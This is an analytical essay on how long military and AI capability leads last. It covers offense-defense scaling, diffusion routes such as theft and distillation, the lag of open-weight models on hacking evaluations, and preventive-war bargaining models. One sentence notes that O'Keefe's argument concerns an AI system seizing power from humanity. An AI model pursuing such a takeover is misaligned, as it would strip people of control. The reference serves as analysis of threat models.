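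Garfinkel and Dafoe tested several changes of this kind, including overlapping discoveries and diminishing returns to effort, and found that the basic pattern held. Their general model has only one round, with all investments made at once. They expect that adding rounds would not usually change the pattern, but they had not studied this in depth. Having only one round is a serious limitation for software, because people never stop searching for flaws, fixing them and rewriting code.

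### Missiles and drones

OD-scaling isn't a general law. Garfinkel and Dafoe list four conditions that together are enough to produce it:

- A defender that fully covers a point can stop almost any attack there.
- With enough investment, the defender can fully cover every point.
- At some lower level of investment, the attacker is likely to find a point where its own coverage far exceeds the defender's.
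- The attack as a whole fails if it fails at every point, and achieves something if it succeeds at one.

Late fixes break the first condition, since a flaw that the defender has found may still be usable.

Missile defence probably breaks the second. Suppose A missiles attack a warship, which fires D interceptors and divides them evenly among the missiles. If each interceptor has a probability P of destroying its target, and each surviving missile has a probability Q of hitting the ship, the expected number of hits is

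Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

If P is 0.7, Q is 1 and the ship fires two interceptors at each missile, 9% of the missiles get through. An attack by 10 missiles then produces 0.9 hits on average, and an attack by 100 produces 9, even though the ship also has ten times as many interceptors. If both sides keep growing in proportion, the attacker keeps gaining without limit. To reverse this, the ship would need something like a solid wall of interceptors. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that this is possible, because so many interceptors would obstruct and destroy one another.

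In 2019, Garfinkel and Dafoe thought a wall of defensive drones was more plausible. Drones can coordinate their movements, hover in place and deal with several attackers in turn, so a large enough swarm might fill the air around a ship. If so, bigger swarms would help attackers at first and defenders later. Garfinkel and Dafoe considered this far from certain, and it assumes that the main defence against drones is other drones. If ships rely mainly on guns, the number of defensive drones matters less.

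The pattern is most useful when a technology gives both sides more of something they already have. In *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance*, a shorter article from 2019, Garfinkel and Dafoe contrast this with the arrival of a new form of force. The first dreadnought battleships were a new form of force, while the race between Britain and Germany to build more of them was growth in numbers. The effects of a new weapon are hard to foresee because they depend on tactics that armies discover by trial and error. Growth in numbers is easier to analyse. Many capability leads begin with something new and end in a race for numbers, so the models are weakest for the early period, when only one side has the capability.

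### Whether long-run stability hides dangerous intervals

Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, argues that history gives little support to fears of a large shift. War deaths per head of world population vary greatly from year to year, but he finds almost no long-run trend between 1400 and 2013, a period in which armies went from swords and horses to tanks and air strikes. The cost of computing has fallen about ten-million-fold since the 1970s, but neither hackers nor defenders have gained a decisive advantage. Sequencing a human genome has become about a million times cheaper without any noticeable rise in biological attacks. His tentative explanation is that every attacker also has something to defend. A state that conquers land must hold it, and a hacker must protect its own computers, so a technology that makes attack easier gives nobody a clear gain.

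O'Keefe, in *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, replies that deaths in war don't measure the balance, because it depends on which two opponents are fighting and because strong defences can increase deaths by making wars longer, as in the First World War. He thinks changes in territory would be a better guide, and notes that four states now control about 30% of the world's land, which would have been impossible in prehistory. This concentration is weak evidence too, since wealth and better administration also help states grow.

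O'Keefe's more important objection is that an attacker needs an advantage only for as long as it takes to win. If the conqueror later has to defend itself against others with the same weapons, that doesn't help the people it has already conquered. O'Keefe is writing about whether an AI system could seize power from humanity, but the point applies to any conquest.

The 100-flaw example shows how such an interval could disappear from long-run figures. Someone who counted usable flaws before and after an attacker's lead would find 9 both times. Even with a continuous record, the interval might barely affect the average. If the number is 81 for six months and 9 for the rest of a fifty-year period, the average is 9.7.

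Fortifications took longer to catch up. According to Trager, R. Daniel Bressler and Allan Dafoe, European siege cannon that fired iron balls made medieval fortresses highly vulnerable in the early fifteenth century. Later in the century, Italian architects developed the *trace italienne*, a fortress with low, thick walls and angled bastions, and its spread offset the cannon's advantage. A comparison of sieges before the cannon and after the new design would find strong fortresses in both periods, but it would miss the castles lost in between.

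Trager and his co-authors also describe how much depends on whether the defender survives long enough to adapt. In 1940, Germany defeated France before the French army could adapt to its armoured tactics. In the second half of 1941, the Soviet Union suffered about four million casualties to similar methods, including three million prisoners. But Moscow was much further from the border than Paris was, and the Soviet army had time to learn to defend in depth and to retreat before the Germans could surround it.

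Tabarrok's evidence therefore gives good reason to doubt that a technology will permanently help attackers once everyone has it, which is a narrower claim than the one in his title. The evidence has little bearing on the period before then, and his explanation is weakest there. The leader doesn't yet have to defend itself against the new capability, because nobody else can use it.

Evidence that such intervals do little damage would still count against O'Keefe, but the graph of war deaths contains very large peaks. He also points out that the worst wars have become deadlier for the world as a whole since 1600. One reader replied that this may only mean that more of the world now fights at the same time. Neither of them separates the wars in which one side had a capability lead from other wars, which the question requires.

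Cybersecurity also might not stay as stable as it was when Tabarrok wrote, before the AI hacking models of 2026. A reader called finm suggested, with some doubt, that speed could favour attack if some part of defence takes a fixed time. If attackers need 60 days to turn a known flaw into a working attack, and organisations need 30 days to install the fix, the delay does no harm. If attackers become ten times faster and installation still takes 30 days, they have a working attack after 6 days and can use it for the remaining 24.

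### The cost of the middle range

Trager, Bressler and Dafoe study a different question, which is how well off states are at each level of the balance. In their model, two equal states repeatedly decide how much to spend on arms and whether to attack. An attack succeeds with probability

mA / (mA + D)

where m is the advantage of attack. At m = 1/3 the attacker needs three times the defender's arms for an even chance. At m = 1 neither attack nor defence has the advantage, and at m = 3 the defender needs three times the attacker's arms.

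They find that states do best when defence has a large advantage, because a small army is then enough to deter an attack. As m rises, deterrence takes more arms, and eventually peace may become impossible to maintain. An extra unit of arms makes the most difference to the outcome of a war around m = 1, where neither attack nor defence has the advantage. If one of two equal states raises its arms by 10%, its chance of winning when it attacks rises by 2.4 percentage points at m = 1, but by less than 2 points at m = 1/3 or m = 3. States at war therefore spend the most on arms around m = 1.

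When attack has a large advantage, wars are more likely but also smaller and shorter. In the model, the chance that a military operation ends in stalemate is 1 / (m + 1), so a war takes four operations on average at m = 1/3, two at m = 1 and about 1.3 at m = 3. Only one state remains after the war, and it no longer needs an army. The middle range is the worst because states there spend heavily on arms in peacetime, and any wars they fight are long and expensive.

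Japan is one of the historical examples. Warlords fought each other for more than a century from 1467, protected by castles that were hard to take. Toyotomi Hideyoshi then used siege cannon and a permanent professional army to subdue them, and from 1600 the country had more than 250 years of peace under one government. But the finding leaves out wars like Hideyoshi's invasion of Korea, which began in 1592 and killed at least hundreds of thousands of people. The model also adds up the welfare of both states, so the total can be high even when one state loses a war and gets nothing from then on.

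The finding has a large exception. Neither state attacks, however easy attack becomes, if even a certain victory would leave it worse off. The paper suggests that nuclear weapons have put many pairs of states in this position. Its October 2024 version had not been peer reviewed when it was posted.

The balance is fixed within the model, so applying the results to states that pass through the middle range is an inference. If attack starts out very difficult and gets easier as both sides acquire more of a capability, they move towards the middle range, where they spend more on arms. With OD-scaling they later move back. If the peak is well beyond m = 1, they cross that range twice, and a slow crossing costs more because they pay for the extra arms every year. States need not be worst off at the level of capability that makes attack easiest. In the flaw example, attackers have the most flaws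 to use at p = 0.5, but those 25 flaws might leave attack far harder than defence or far easier.

The model also gives both states the same m, whereas a lead makes attack easier for one than for the other. Trager and his co-authors think their main effects would hold if m differed between the states, but they did not work this out. The end of a lead is easier to analyse because both states then have the same m again. In the earlier example of two technologies, m starts at 1/3. Once both states have the technology that favours defence, m falls to 1/6 and each can keep the peace with fewer arms than before. Once both have the one that favours attack, m rises to 2/3 and each has to spend more on arms for as long as peace lasts.

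## What determines how long a lead lasts

Once two rivals have the same technology, whether it favours attack or defence affects how safe each of them is. How soon the lagging rival catches up depends on how many ways it has to get the technology and how much work it still has to do after getting it.

### How a rival gets the capability

A lead starts to weaken when the leader shows that the capability works. Rivals then know that money spent on developing it won't be wasted, as governments knew about nuclear weapons after the atomic bombings of 1945. Rivals still don't know how to build the capability from this proof alone, but it speeds up the other ways the capability spreads.

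Independent development is usually slow, but a leader can do little to prevent it. The United States tested the first two-stage hydrogen bomb in November 1952, and Soviet physicists worked out a design of the same kind in 1954. *Stalin and the Bomb* (Holloway, 1994) credits them with most of the work. Espionage helped them less than one might expect, because the American hydrogen bomb design that the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed to the Soviet Union in the 1940s would not have worked.

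Captured equipment can save years of design work. In 1958 a Taiwanese pilot fired an American Sidewinder missile that stuck in a Chinese fighter without exploding. The fighter landed, Soviet engineers got the missile, and the Soviet air force had a close copy within about three years. Copying the American B-29 bomber took longer. Three B-29s landed in the Soviet Far East in 1944, and Andrei Tupolev's design bureau took one apart and copied it almost piece by piece. The copy flew in 1947 and entered service in 1949.

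A state can often get a weapon sooner by buying it than by copying it. Ethiopia defeated an Italian army at Adwa in 1896, two years before Omdurman, with modern rifles from Europe, including some from Italy. Software spreads even more easily, because a stolen or leaked hacking tool can be duplicated for free.

AI capabilities can also spread by distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, researchers at the security firm Graphistry suggested in June 2026 that the Chinese company Z.ai had distilled its model GLM-5.2 from two leading American models. The claim is unproven, and Z.ai did not respond to Axios.

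Z.ai then released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model, which means it published the trained parameters and anyone with suitable computers can download, run and modify the model. A company that sells access to a closed model can ban a user or withdraw the model, but nobody can recall copies of published parameters.

### Adding the routes together

Suppose a rival could develop, steal or buy a capability, and each route has a constant yearly rate of success. A rate of 0.5 means that the rival would need two years on average by that route alone. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) applies a standard result: if the routes are independent, their rates add, and the expected time until one succeeds is one divided by the total.

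Expected lead = 1 / (λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃)

Each λ is the rate of one route. Suppose the yearly rates are 0.3 for development, 0.5 for theft and 0.2 for purchase. The total is 1, so the expected lead is one year. If the leader makes theft impossible, the total falls to 0.5 and the expected lead doubles to two years.

A lead that lasts one year on average could turn out much shorter or longer. The chance that it lasts more than t years is e^(−λt), where λ is now the total rate. If λ is 1 per year, the lead has an even chance of ending within about eight months and a 5% chance of lasting more than three years.

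How much time the leader gains by closing one route depends on which others are open. If it stops only the purchases, through an export ban, the total rate falls from 1 to 0.8 and the expected lead grows by three months. If it has already made theft impossible, the same ban cuts the rate from 0.5 to 0.3 and adds 16 months, more than five times as much. A leader that can close only one route may find this discouraging, since most of the benefit comes from closing the last few.

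Rivals also adapt. If a state that can no longer steal the capability spends the money on its own laboratories, and its development rate rises from 0.3 to 0.6, the expected lead is 15 months rather than two years.

Commey's main point is that actors get similar capabilities by other means at different rates, so withholding an AI model delays only those who have no alternative. In his illustrative baseline, the rate is 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for ordinary defenders, so the attackers wait just over a year on average and the defenders about 17 months. A government that withholds a model to delay a hostile state should therefore estimate that state's rate, which may be far higher than everyone else's.

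Constant rates suit theft or a leak, which could happen on any day, better than they suit development. A state that needs at least three years to build a reactor has no chance of producing plutonium in the first year and a good chance in the fifth. Commey also notes that the formula rules out common shocks, which are events that change several rates at once. A shortage of chips, for example, could delay both a rival's own AI research and its attempts at distillation. The leader's first public success is another common shock, because it can speed up development and make rivals more willing to pay spies or arms dealers.

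### From access to effective use

After first access, a rival still has work to do before the lead ends. To work out how long this takes, Commey adds the durations of steps that must happen in sequence and counts only the slowest of any steps that can run in parallel.

Suppose a rival needs one year on average to get a design and then two years to build the weapon and train its crews. The expected lead is three years. If the leader makes theft impossible, as in the example above, getting the design takes two years on average and the expected lead becomes four years. Doubling the wait for the design therefore lengthens the lead by only a third.

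If a rival does the work in parallel, the leader may gain no time by protecting the design. A rival that needs 6 months for the design, 18 for a factory and 24 to train crews will be ready after 24 months, whether a spy delivers the design on the first day or the leader's security delays it by a year. This is one reason famous thefts sometimes have little visible effect on the military balance.

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the American political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that how quickly militaries adopt an innovation they know about depends on its financial and organisational requirements. The financial requirement depends on the cost of each unit and whether civilian industry already makes the underlying technology. The organisational requirement is how far a military has to change its recruitment, training, career paths and ideas about its main task. Horowitz judges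 a military's ability to change by how broadly it defines its task, how much it spends on experiments, and how old and settled it is.

An expensive innovation that needs little reorganisation will spread to rich states, which usually helps those that are already strong. A cheap one that needs major reorganisation may favour newcomers with no old habits to give up. When an innovation is expensive and also needs major reorganisation, few rivals can adopt it and the lead should last longest. Horowitz adds that states unable to adopt an innovation may instead look for a counter to it, ally with a state that has it, or avoid conflicts where they would face it.

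Aircraft carriers are his example of an innovation that is both costly and disruptive. Britain had the first carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918. But it had just moved its naval airmen into the new Royal Air Force, and the navy did not regain full control of its own aviation until 1939. By then the United States and Japan were ahead in using carriers as the centre of a fleet. Few other states have done this since, although photographs and descriptions of carriers have been public for a century.

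Suicide bombing, at the other extreme, costs very little. Hezbollah used it in the early 1980s and the Tamil Tigers from 1987, but older groups such as the IRA in Northern Ireland and ETA in Spain never did. Horowitz plausibly attributes this to their settled structures and methods, but the IRA and ETA also depended on communities that might have turned against them for using it. With so few cases, it is hard to separate the effects of organisation and motive.

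Organisational capacity is also difficult to judge in advance. An observer who knows that a navy failed to adopt the carrier will easily find signs that the navy was rigid. Horowitz's indicators reduce this danger because they can be checked before the outcome is known, though they are rough. His theory is most useful for comparing innovations. If users must rebuild a service around a capability, the date when a rival first acquires an example is a poor guide to when the lead will end.

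### Whether a rival can copy a complex weapon

Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that copying a rival's weapons has become much harder since the late nineteenth century because weapons have become more complex. By their account, a 1930s combat aircraft had hundreds of components and a 2010s one had about 300,000. Each part affects others, so a small change in the shape of an air intake may affect the engine, the radar signature and the software. Solving such problems takes engineers with years of experience on similar aircraft, and drawings record the finished design but little of what those engineers learned.

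Their evidence is a comparison between Germany before 1914 and China a century later. Germany copied Britain's dreadnought battleships within a few years because its shipyards, steelworks and gunmakers already had most of the necessary skills. China set out to match the American F-22, a stealth fighter designed to be hard to detect by radar. It had money, access to a global market in components, and stolen data. In 2016 a Chinese businessman, Su Bin, pleaded guilty in an American court to helping hackers steal files on military aircraft, including the F-22. Even so, China's J-20 entered service more than 11 years after the F-22, and the early aircraft flew with Russian engines because Chinese industry could not yet make good enough ones.

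Stealth also shows that the basic idea may be of little use on its own. Lockheed's engineers used a method for calculating radar reflections that a Soviet physicist, Pyotr Ufimtsev, had published in 1962. In 1999 a Serbian missile crew shot down an American F-117 stealth aircraft, which gave other states a chance to study the wreckage. Russia and China still needed many more years to bring their own stealth aircraft into service. The contrast with the Sidewinder, a small missile with few moving parts, fits the argument.

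Two cases a century apart are weak evidence for a general rule, and the J-20's performance is secret. China has also built more J-20s than the 187 F-22s the United States put into service. A rival that wants to fight near its own coast may not need aircraft as good as the leader's if it has enough of them. Gilli and Gilli give good reason to expect that a rival will take a long time to make an equal copy of a complex weapon, but the lead may lose much of its military value before then.

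Their argument also applies only to making a weapon, not to buying one. In their 2016 article, *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?*, they expected armed drones to spread more slowly than many people feared, because making them requires an advanced industry and using them requires trained crews, bases and communication links. Most states avoided the industrial problem by buying drones. Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2022), in *Who's Prone to Drone?*, trace much of the spread to China's entry into the export market around 2011.

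### Four lead times

The table gives dates of entry into service for ships and aircraft, first tests for bombs, and first use in combat for drones. The battleship dates come from Massie's *Dreadnought* (1991), a history of the naval rivalry between Britain and Germany.

| Capability | Leader | Rival | Interval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreadnought battleship | Britain, December 1906 | Germany, October 1909 | 2 years 10 months | Massie |
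| Hydrogen bomb | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, August 1953 (one stage) or November 1955 (two stages) | 9 months or 3 years | Holloway |
| Stealth aircraft | United States, 1983 (F-117) or 2005 (F-22) | China, 2017 (J-20) | About 34 or 12 years | Gilli and Gilli |
| Armed drone | United States, 2001 | Many buyers from about 2011 | About 10 years | Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann |

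The American lead in hydrogen bombs can be measured to the Soviet test of 1953 or to that of 1955, because the 1953 device used fusion but had only one stage. It exploded with the force of about 400,000 tons of TNT, compared with about 10 million for the American test of 1952, and its design could not be scaled up to match. But the American device weighed more than 70 tons and needed refrigerated fuel, so no bomber could carry it. The United States had a few usable hydrogen bombs in 1954, and a Soviet aircraft dropped a two-stage bomb in the 1955 test. The lead in usable bombs was therefore probably closer to two years than to three.

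HMS *Dreadnought* had ten 12-inch guns where earlier battleships usually had four, and steam turbines made it faster. It made all the older battleships second-rate, and Britain had far more of those than any rival. Admiral Sir Frederick Richards, a former head of the navy, complained that the whole British fleet had been "morally scrapped and labelled obsolete".

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that Britain has 40 older battleships and Germany has 20, so Germany must build 20 to draw level. Then a new type makes the old ships nearly worthless. If Britain has built four of the new type and Germany two, Germany needs only two more. Britain still leads by two to one in the new type, but Germany can now close the gap in a year or two instead of a generation.

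Admiral Sir John Fisher, who pushed *Dreadnought* through, could reply that another country was about to build a ship like it. The American Congress had authorised two battleships with a similar main armament in March 1905, seven months before Britain began building *Dreadnought*. Japan had begun a ship designed to carry only heavy guns, though it finished the ship with a mixture. The formula's rate of independent development was therefore already high, and waiting would not have protected Britain's older fleet for long. By moving first, Britain made Germany stop and redesign its own ships. Germany also had to widen the Kiel Canal, which linked its two coasts, to let its dreadnoughts through, and it finished only in 1914. When war began that summer, Britain still led Germany by about three to two in dreadnoughts, mostly because it could afford to build more of them.

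The lead in armed drones lasted a long time for a fairly simple aircraft, which suggests that the lack of willing sellers mattered more than complexity. Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann count three countries with armed drones by 2010 and 18 more by 2019, most of which bought from China. A lead that depends on a few suppliers refusing to sell can end quickly when a new supplier enters the market.

### Cheaper computing

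The cost of training an AI model to a given level of performance keeps falling. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) report in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. The cost fell because chips became cheaper for the same performance and better training methods needed fewer calculations.

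Falling costs have two effects. The access effect is that more people can afford an existing capability. The performance effect is that those who keep spending the same amount get a better model than before. For example, when costs fall, a large developer might be the first to reach a new capability. After a further fall, a medium-sized company reaches it too, and later an individual does. By then the large developer has moved on to something better, so it still leads even though the earlier capability has spread to everybody.

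Their figures allow a rough estimate of the lag. The price of computing power for AI halved about every two years, and the amount needed for image recognition halved about every nine months. Together these halve the cost of a given result every six and a half months. If budgets stay constant, the lag is

Halving time × log₂(leader's budget / follower's budget)

A follower with a tenth of the leader's budget must wait for the training cost to halve about 3.3 times, which takes 22 months. With a hundredth of the budget, the wait is 43 months. The language model GPT-3 fits this estimate quite well. It cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

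Budgets change over time, and when leaders raise their spending faster than followers, the lag grows with each new capability. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. Leaders have also become more secretive about their methods. OpenAI published the details of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none for GPT-4. As a result, followers now get some efficiency gains only through leaks, independent discovery or employees who change jobs.

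A performance ceiling has the opposite effect. Programs have read handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a leader gains almost nothing from spending more, and everyone else catches up. If hacking has such a ceiling, the leader's model and its rivals' models will eventually be about equally good at finding flaws. If it doesn't, an older capability can spread widely while the leader keeps a better one, which it might use for defence.

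### How far behind open-weight models are

Open-weight models give the best available measure of how quickly AI capabilities reach anyone who wants them. In May 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI, using a capabilities index that combines many tests, found that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January. Its estimate for January 2023 to October 2025 was three months.

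Epoch AI's method favours the open models. For each day, it finds the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open one. If the open model's score has to be strictly higher, the average lag rises to six months. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April 2026, below the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored five months earlier. Epoch AI's average gap of 8 points is also about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart.

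Even so, these lags are much shorter than would be expected from the computing figures alone. Epoch AI estimates, with low confidence, that GPT-5 took about 11 times as much computing to train as Kimi K2.5. If the computing needed halved every nine months, that would mean a lag of more than two and a half years, but Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 in under six months. Training methods for language models may improve faster than those for image recognition did, and followers can learn from published research and from the leaders' own models. The figures do not show how much each contributed.

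Public tests probably make the lag look too short. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers aim more directly at the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But private tests could overstate the gap, according to the same analysis, if the people running them use outside hosting services that degrade the open models.

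*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found a similar difference. It judged GLM-5.2's overall ability comparable to that of GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier. On a public test of software engineering, GLM-5.2 scored 75%, against 90% for Mythos Preview, a closed model from Anthropic. On a private software engineering test written by CAISI, the scores were 42% and 80%. Both models scored above 95% on nearly every school mathematics competition test, so those tests can no longer measure a lead.

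For hacking, CAISI placed the open model GLM-5.2 level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, a closed model about four months older. One of CAISI's tests gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs, and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. GLM-5.2 completed 21% of the possible steps, compared with 38% for Opus 4.8 and 57% for Mythos Preview. The four-month lag is measured against an older model that GLM-5.2 has already matched, so it can't be used to predict when anyone will match the newest models.

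The most direct comparison is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026. It reports tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. This lag of 4 to 7 months was shorter than the 6 to 10 months AISI had measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

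AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. A model that stops halfway may lack hacking skill, or it may have lost track of a long plan. The simulated networks also have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the results show what a model can do against a weak target. AISI did not tune the open models for the tasks, so it thinks it slightly underestimated them. It also warns that the narrowing does not predict how soon an open model will repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

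All these figures measure the lead from a closed model's public release. A developer can use its model before then, and Epoch AI notes that leading companies sometimes withhold their best models, so the lead over the public is longer than the figures show. The lead over a particular rival may be shorter, because a state could steal a closed model or build its own without releasing it. The Chinese company 360 Technology said in June 2026 that it had its own version of Mythos, though Axios reported no independent test of the claim.

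The lead over an ordinary criminal also depends on safeguards and skill. CAISI tested the closed models with some of their safeguards switched off, and the public versions refuse more. GLM-5.2, an open model, never refused in CAISI's trials of attack development. So for someone without special access, the practical gap between closed and open models is smaller than the scores suggest. But many attackers still can't make good use of the models they download. Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security told Axios that the skill needed to use AI at scale had not caught up with the desire to do so. Large models also need expensive computers, although Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that models small enough to run on a home machine match the performance of the leading ones within a year or less.

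Later measurements do not show a steady trend. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's index of hacking ability to put the best open-weight model, by then GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind. The index uses different tests from AISI's, so this is weak evidence that the gap had widened again.

The United States and its AI companies were meanwhile trying to close two of the routes. The Commerce Department tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese firms through data centres elsewhere in Asia, and Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that such measures could increase the lag of Chinese models from between three and six months to about nine. This is a journalist's estimate, but a longer lag is consistent with the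 formula, as long as Chinese developers cannot make up the loss by other routes.

The newest figures are in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which counts the days between a closed model reaching a score and the first open-weight model matching it. On 3 December 2026, it put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's open-weight model Ergo 177 days behind. Tom's Hardware reports that the same Kimi model scored 47 on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, while the leading closed model scored 65. A three-month lag can coincide with a gap that large if the leading closed models have just improved sharply. The lag will then grow by a day every day until an open-weight model reaches the new level.

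## Why a lead that will end creates pressure to strike

A government that is ahead usually expects its rival to catch up, even if it can't say when. It can attack before then, or wait and deal with a rival as well armed as itself. It may have a reason to attack even if it never expects the rival to attack it, though people often explain preventive war by the fear that the rival will attack once it is strong enough.

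### A promise the rival cannot keep

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argues that because war destroys lives and property, there should always be some way to divide whatever two states are quarrelling over that leaves both better off than fighting. They may still fight because they misjudge each other's strength or resolve, which each has reasons to bluff about. Or they may see a good bargain but be unable to trust each other to keep it, since no authority stands above them to enforce it. Fearon calls this a commitment problem and treats preventive war as an example.

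Suppose two states divide a prize worth 1 today and another worth 1 tomorrow. If they go to war, the winner takes that day's prize and any later one, and fighting lowers the leader's total by 0.1. The leader has an 80% chance of winning a war today, but only a 50% chance tomorrow, because the rival will have the capability by then.

If the leader attacks today, it can expect 2 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 1.5. If it keeps the peace, the most the rival can give it today is the whole prize, worth 1. Tomorrow the rival makes the offers, and it needs to give only what the leader could get by fighting then, which is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.4, so the leader attacks.

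If war also costs the rival 0.1, the rival can expect only 2 × 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.3 from fighting today. An agreement that gave the leader 0.8 on each day would leave the leader with a total of 1.6 and the rival with 0.4, which is more than either gets from war. But tomorrow the rival could offer 0.4 instead of 0.8, and the leader would have to accept. The leader therefore has no reason to rely on the rival's promise, even if the rival is sincere today.

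The table varies the leader's chances of winning and leaves everything else the same.

| Leader's chance today | Leader's chance tomorrow | Value of war today | Most that peace can be worth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 1.5 | 1.7 | Peace |
| 80% | 65% | 1.5 | 1.55 | Peace |
| 80% | 50% | 1.5 | 1.4 | War |
| 60% | 30% | 1.1 | 1.2 | Peace |

A large lead that will last creates no pressure to strike, because the leader can get what it wants by threatening war. A leader with an 80% chance of winning today attacks only if it expects its chance tomorrow to be below 60%. A leader that starts at 60% can lose 30 percentage points without attacking, because war today is worth less to it and the rival can concede enough to prevent an attack.

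How fast the leader's chance of winning falls also matters. With three days instead of two, war on the first day is worth 3 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 2.3. If the leader's chance drops to 50% on the second day and stays there, peace is worth at most 1.9, so the leader attacks. If it drops to 72% on the second day and reaches 50% only on the third, peace is worth up to 2.34, so the leader waits. It waits again on the second day, because peace is then worth slightly more than war (1.4 against 1.34).

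These results depend on the rival making the offers once it has caught up. If the leader still made them, the rival would accept 0.4 on the second day of the original example rather than fight. The leader could then keep 0.6 that day, which would make peace worth 1.6 to it.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, derives a more general condition. If two states bargain over a long series of prizes and care almost as much about later ones as about the next, the declining state attacks when

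Δ(1 − d) > d

Here Δ is how far the leader's chance of winning is about to fall, and d is the share of the prizes that a war would destroy. If war destroys a tenth, a fall of just over 11 percentage points is enough, but if it destroys a fifth, the fall has to be more than 25 points. If it destroys half, the fall would have to exceed 100 points, so no loss of a lead could justify the war. Unlike in the two-day example, the leader's starting chance doesn't affect this threshold, because one day's concessions make little difference over a long series.

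Powell describes a separate reason to attack. Deterring a stronger rival may require maintaining a large army indefinitely, and a war that removes the rival could cost less.

In Fearon's account, the declining state fears "the peace it will have to accept" more than a future attack. His example is Germany in 1914, whose leaders watched Russia's army grow. Even if a stronger Russia never attacked, it could push harder in the Balkans and endanger Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally. Russia could have promised restraint, but nobody could have made it keep the promise ten years later. Fearon doesn't think this problem alone caused the war, since Germany seems to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, but the problem made German leaders more willing to risk war.

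He also notes that a rising state can give up some of the sources of its new strength, and may gain by doing so if this prevents an attack. In the two-day example, the rival would avoid the war by accepting limits on its weapons that let the leader's chance fall only to 65%. This works only if the rival cannot quickly undo the limits.

### Closing and opening windows

Van Evera uses "window of opportunity" for a fading chance to attack and "window of vulnerability" for a growing exposure to attack. He argues that a state whose window is closing tends to rush its diplomacy and puts little trust in agreements that a stronger rival could later ignore. Fearon credits Van Evera as the only scholar he knew of who had already analysed at some length how preventive war depends on such agreements.

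When a lead ends, the leader becomes less able to attack its rival and more exposed to attack itself. Which change is larger depends on whether the technology favours attack or defence. In the earlier example of two technologies, when the rival catches up in the one that favours defence, the leader's chance of a successful attack falls by about 26 percentage points and the rival's rises by only about 7. With the technology that favours attack, the leader's chance falls by about 17 points and the rival's rises by about 26. A government that wants its neighbour's land therefore has more reason to attack before its lead ends when the technology favours defence, while one that wants only to be safe has more reason to do so when the technology favours attack.

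### When nobody knows the date

A leader usually doesn't know when its rival will catch up. In the two-day example, suppose the rival has only a chance q of getting the capability overnight. If the rival fails, the leader can still expect 0.7 from fighting tomorrow. Peace is therefore worth up to 1.7 − 0.3q to the leader, so it attacks only if q is above two-thirds. A leader that puts the chance at one half waits. If the rival then succeeds, the leader ends up with at most 1.4 and will wish it had attacked, even though waiting was the better choice given the odds.

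Bas and Coe (2012), in *Arms Diffusion and War*, build a longer model on this uncertainty. Each year, the rival acquires the capability with probability λ. The leader attacks if

p₁ − c + kλ(p₁ − p₂) > 1 + kλ(c + r)

where p₁ is its chance of winning while it leads, p₂ is its chance once both sides have the capability, c and r are the yearly costs of war to the leader and the rival, and k is the weight it gives to the future. Suppose p₁ is 0.8, p₂ is 0.5, each side's cost is 0.05 and k is 9, which means that a prize next year is worth 90% of a prize now. The leader then attacks if λ is above about 14% a year. Below that, when it expects to wait more than about seven years for the rival to succeed, the rival can still buy peace. If the costs of war add up to more than the fall in the leader's chance, it never attacks, however soon the rival will succeed.

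As a rival's programme advances, its chance of succeeding in any given year usually rises. Bas and Coe show that the leader's reason to attack then grows from year to year, so the leader may put off war and its losses until the rival seems close to success. But the rival may succeed first. If its chances of success in successive years are 2%, 5% and 10%, a leader that plans to strike after three years has about a one-in-six chance of being too late.

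The leader's incentive to strike before its lead ends gives the rival a reason to hide its progress. If the leader could watch the whole programme, it would attack just before the programme succeeded. Without that information, it knows only that success could come in any of many years, and the chance in any single year may seem too small to justify a war.

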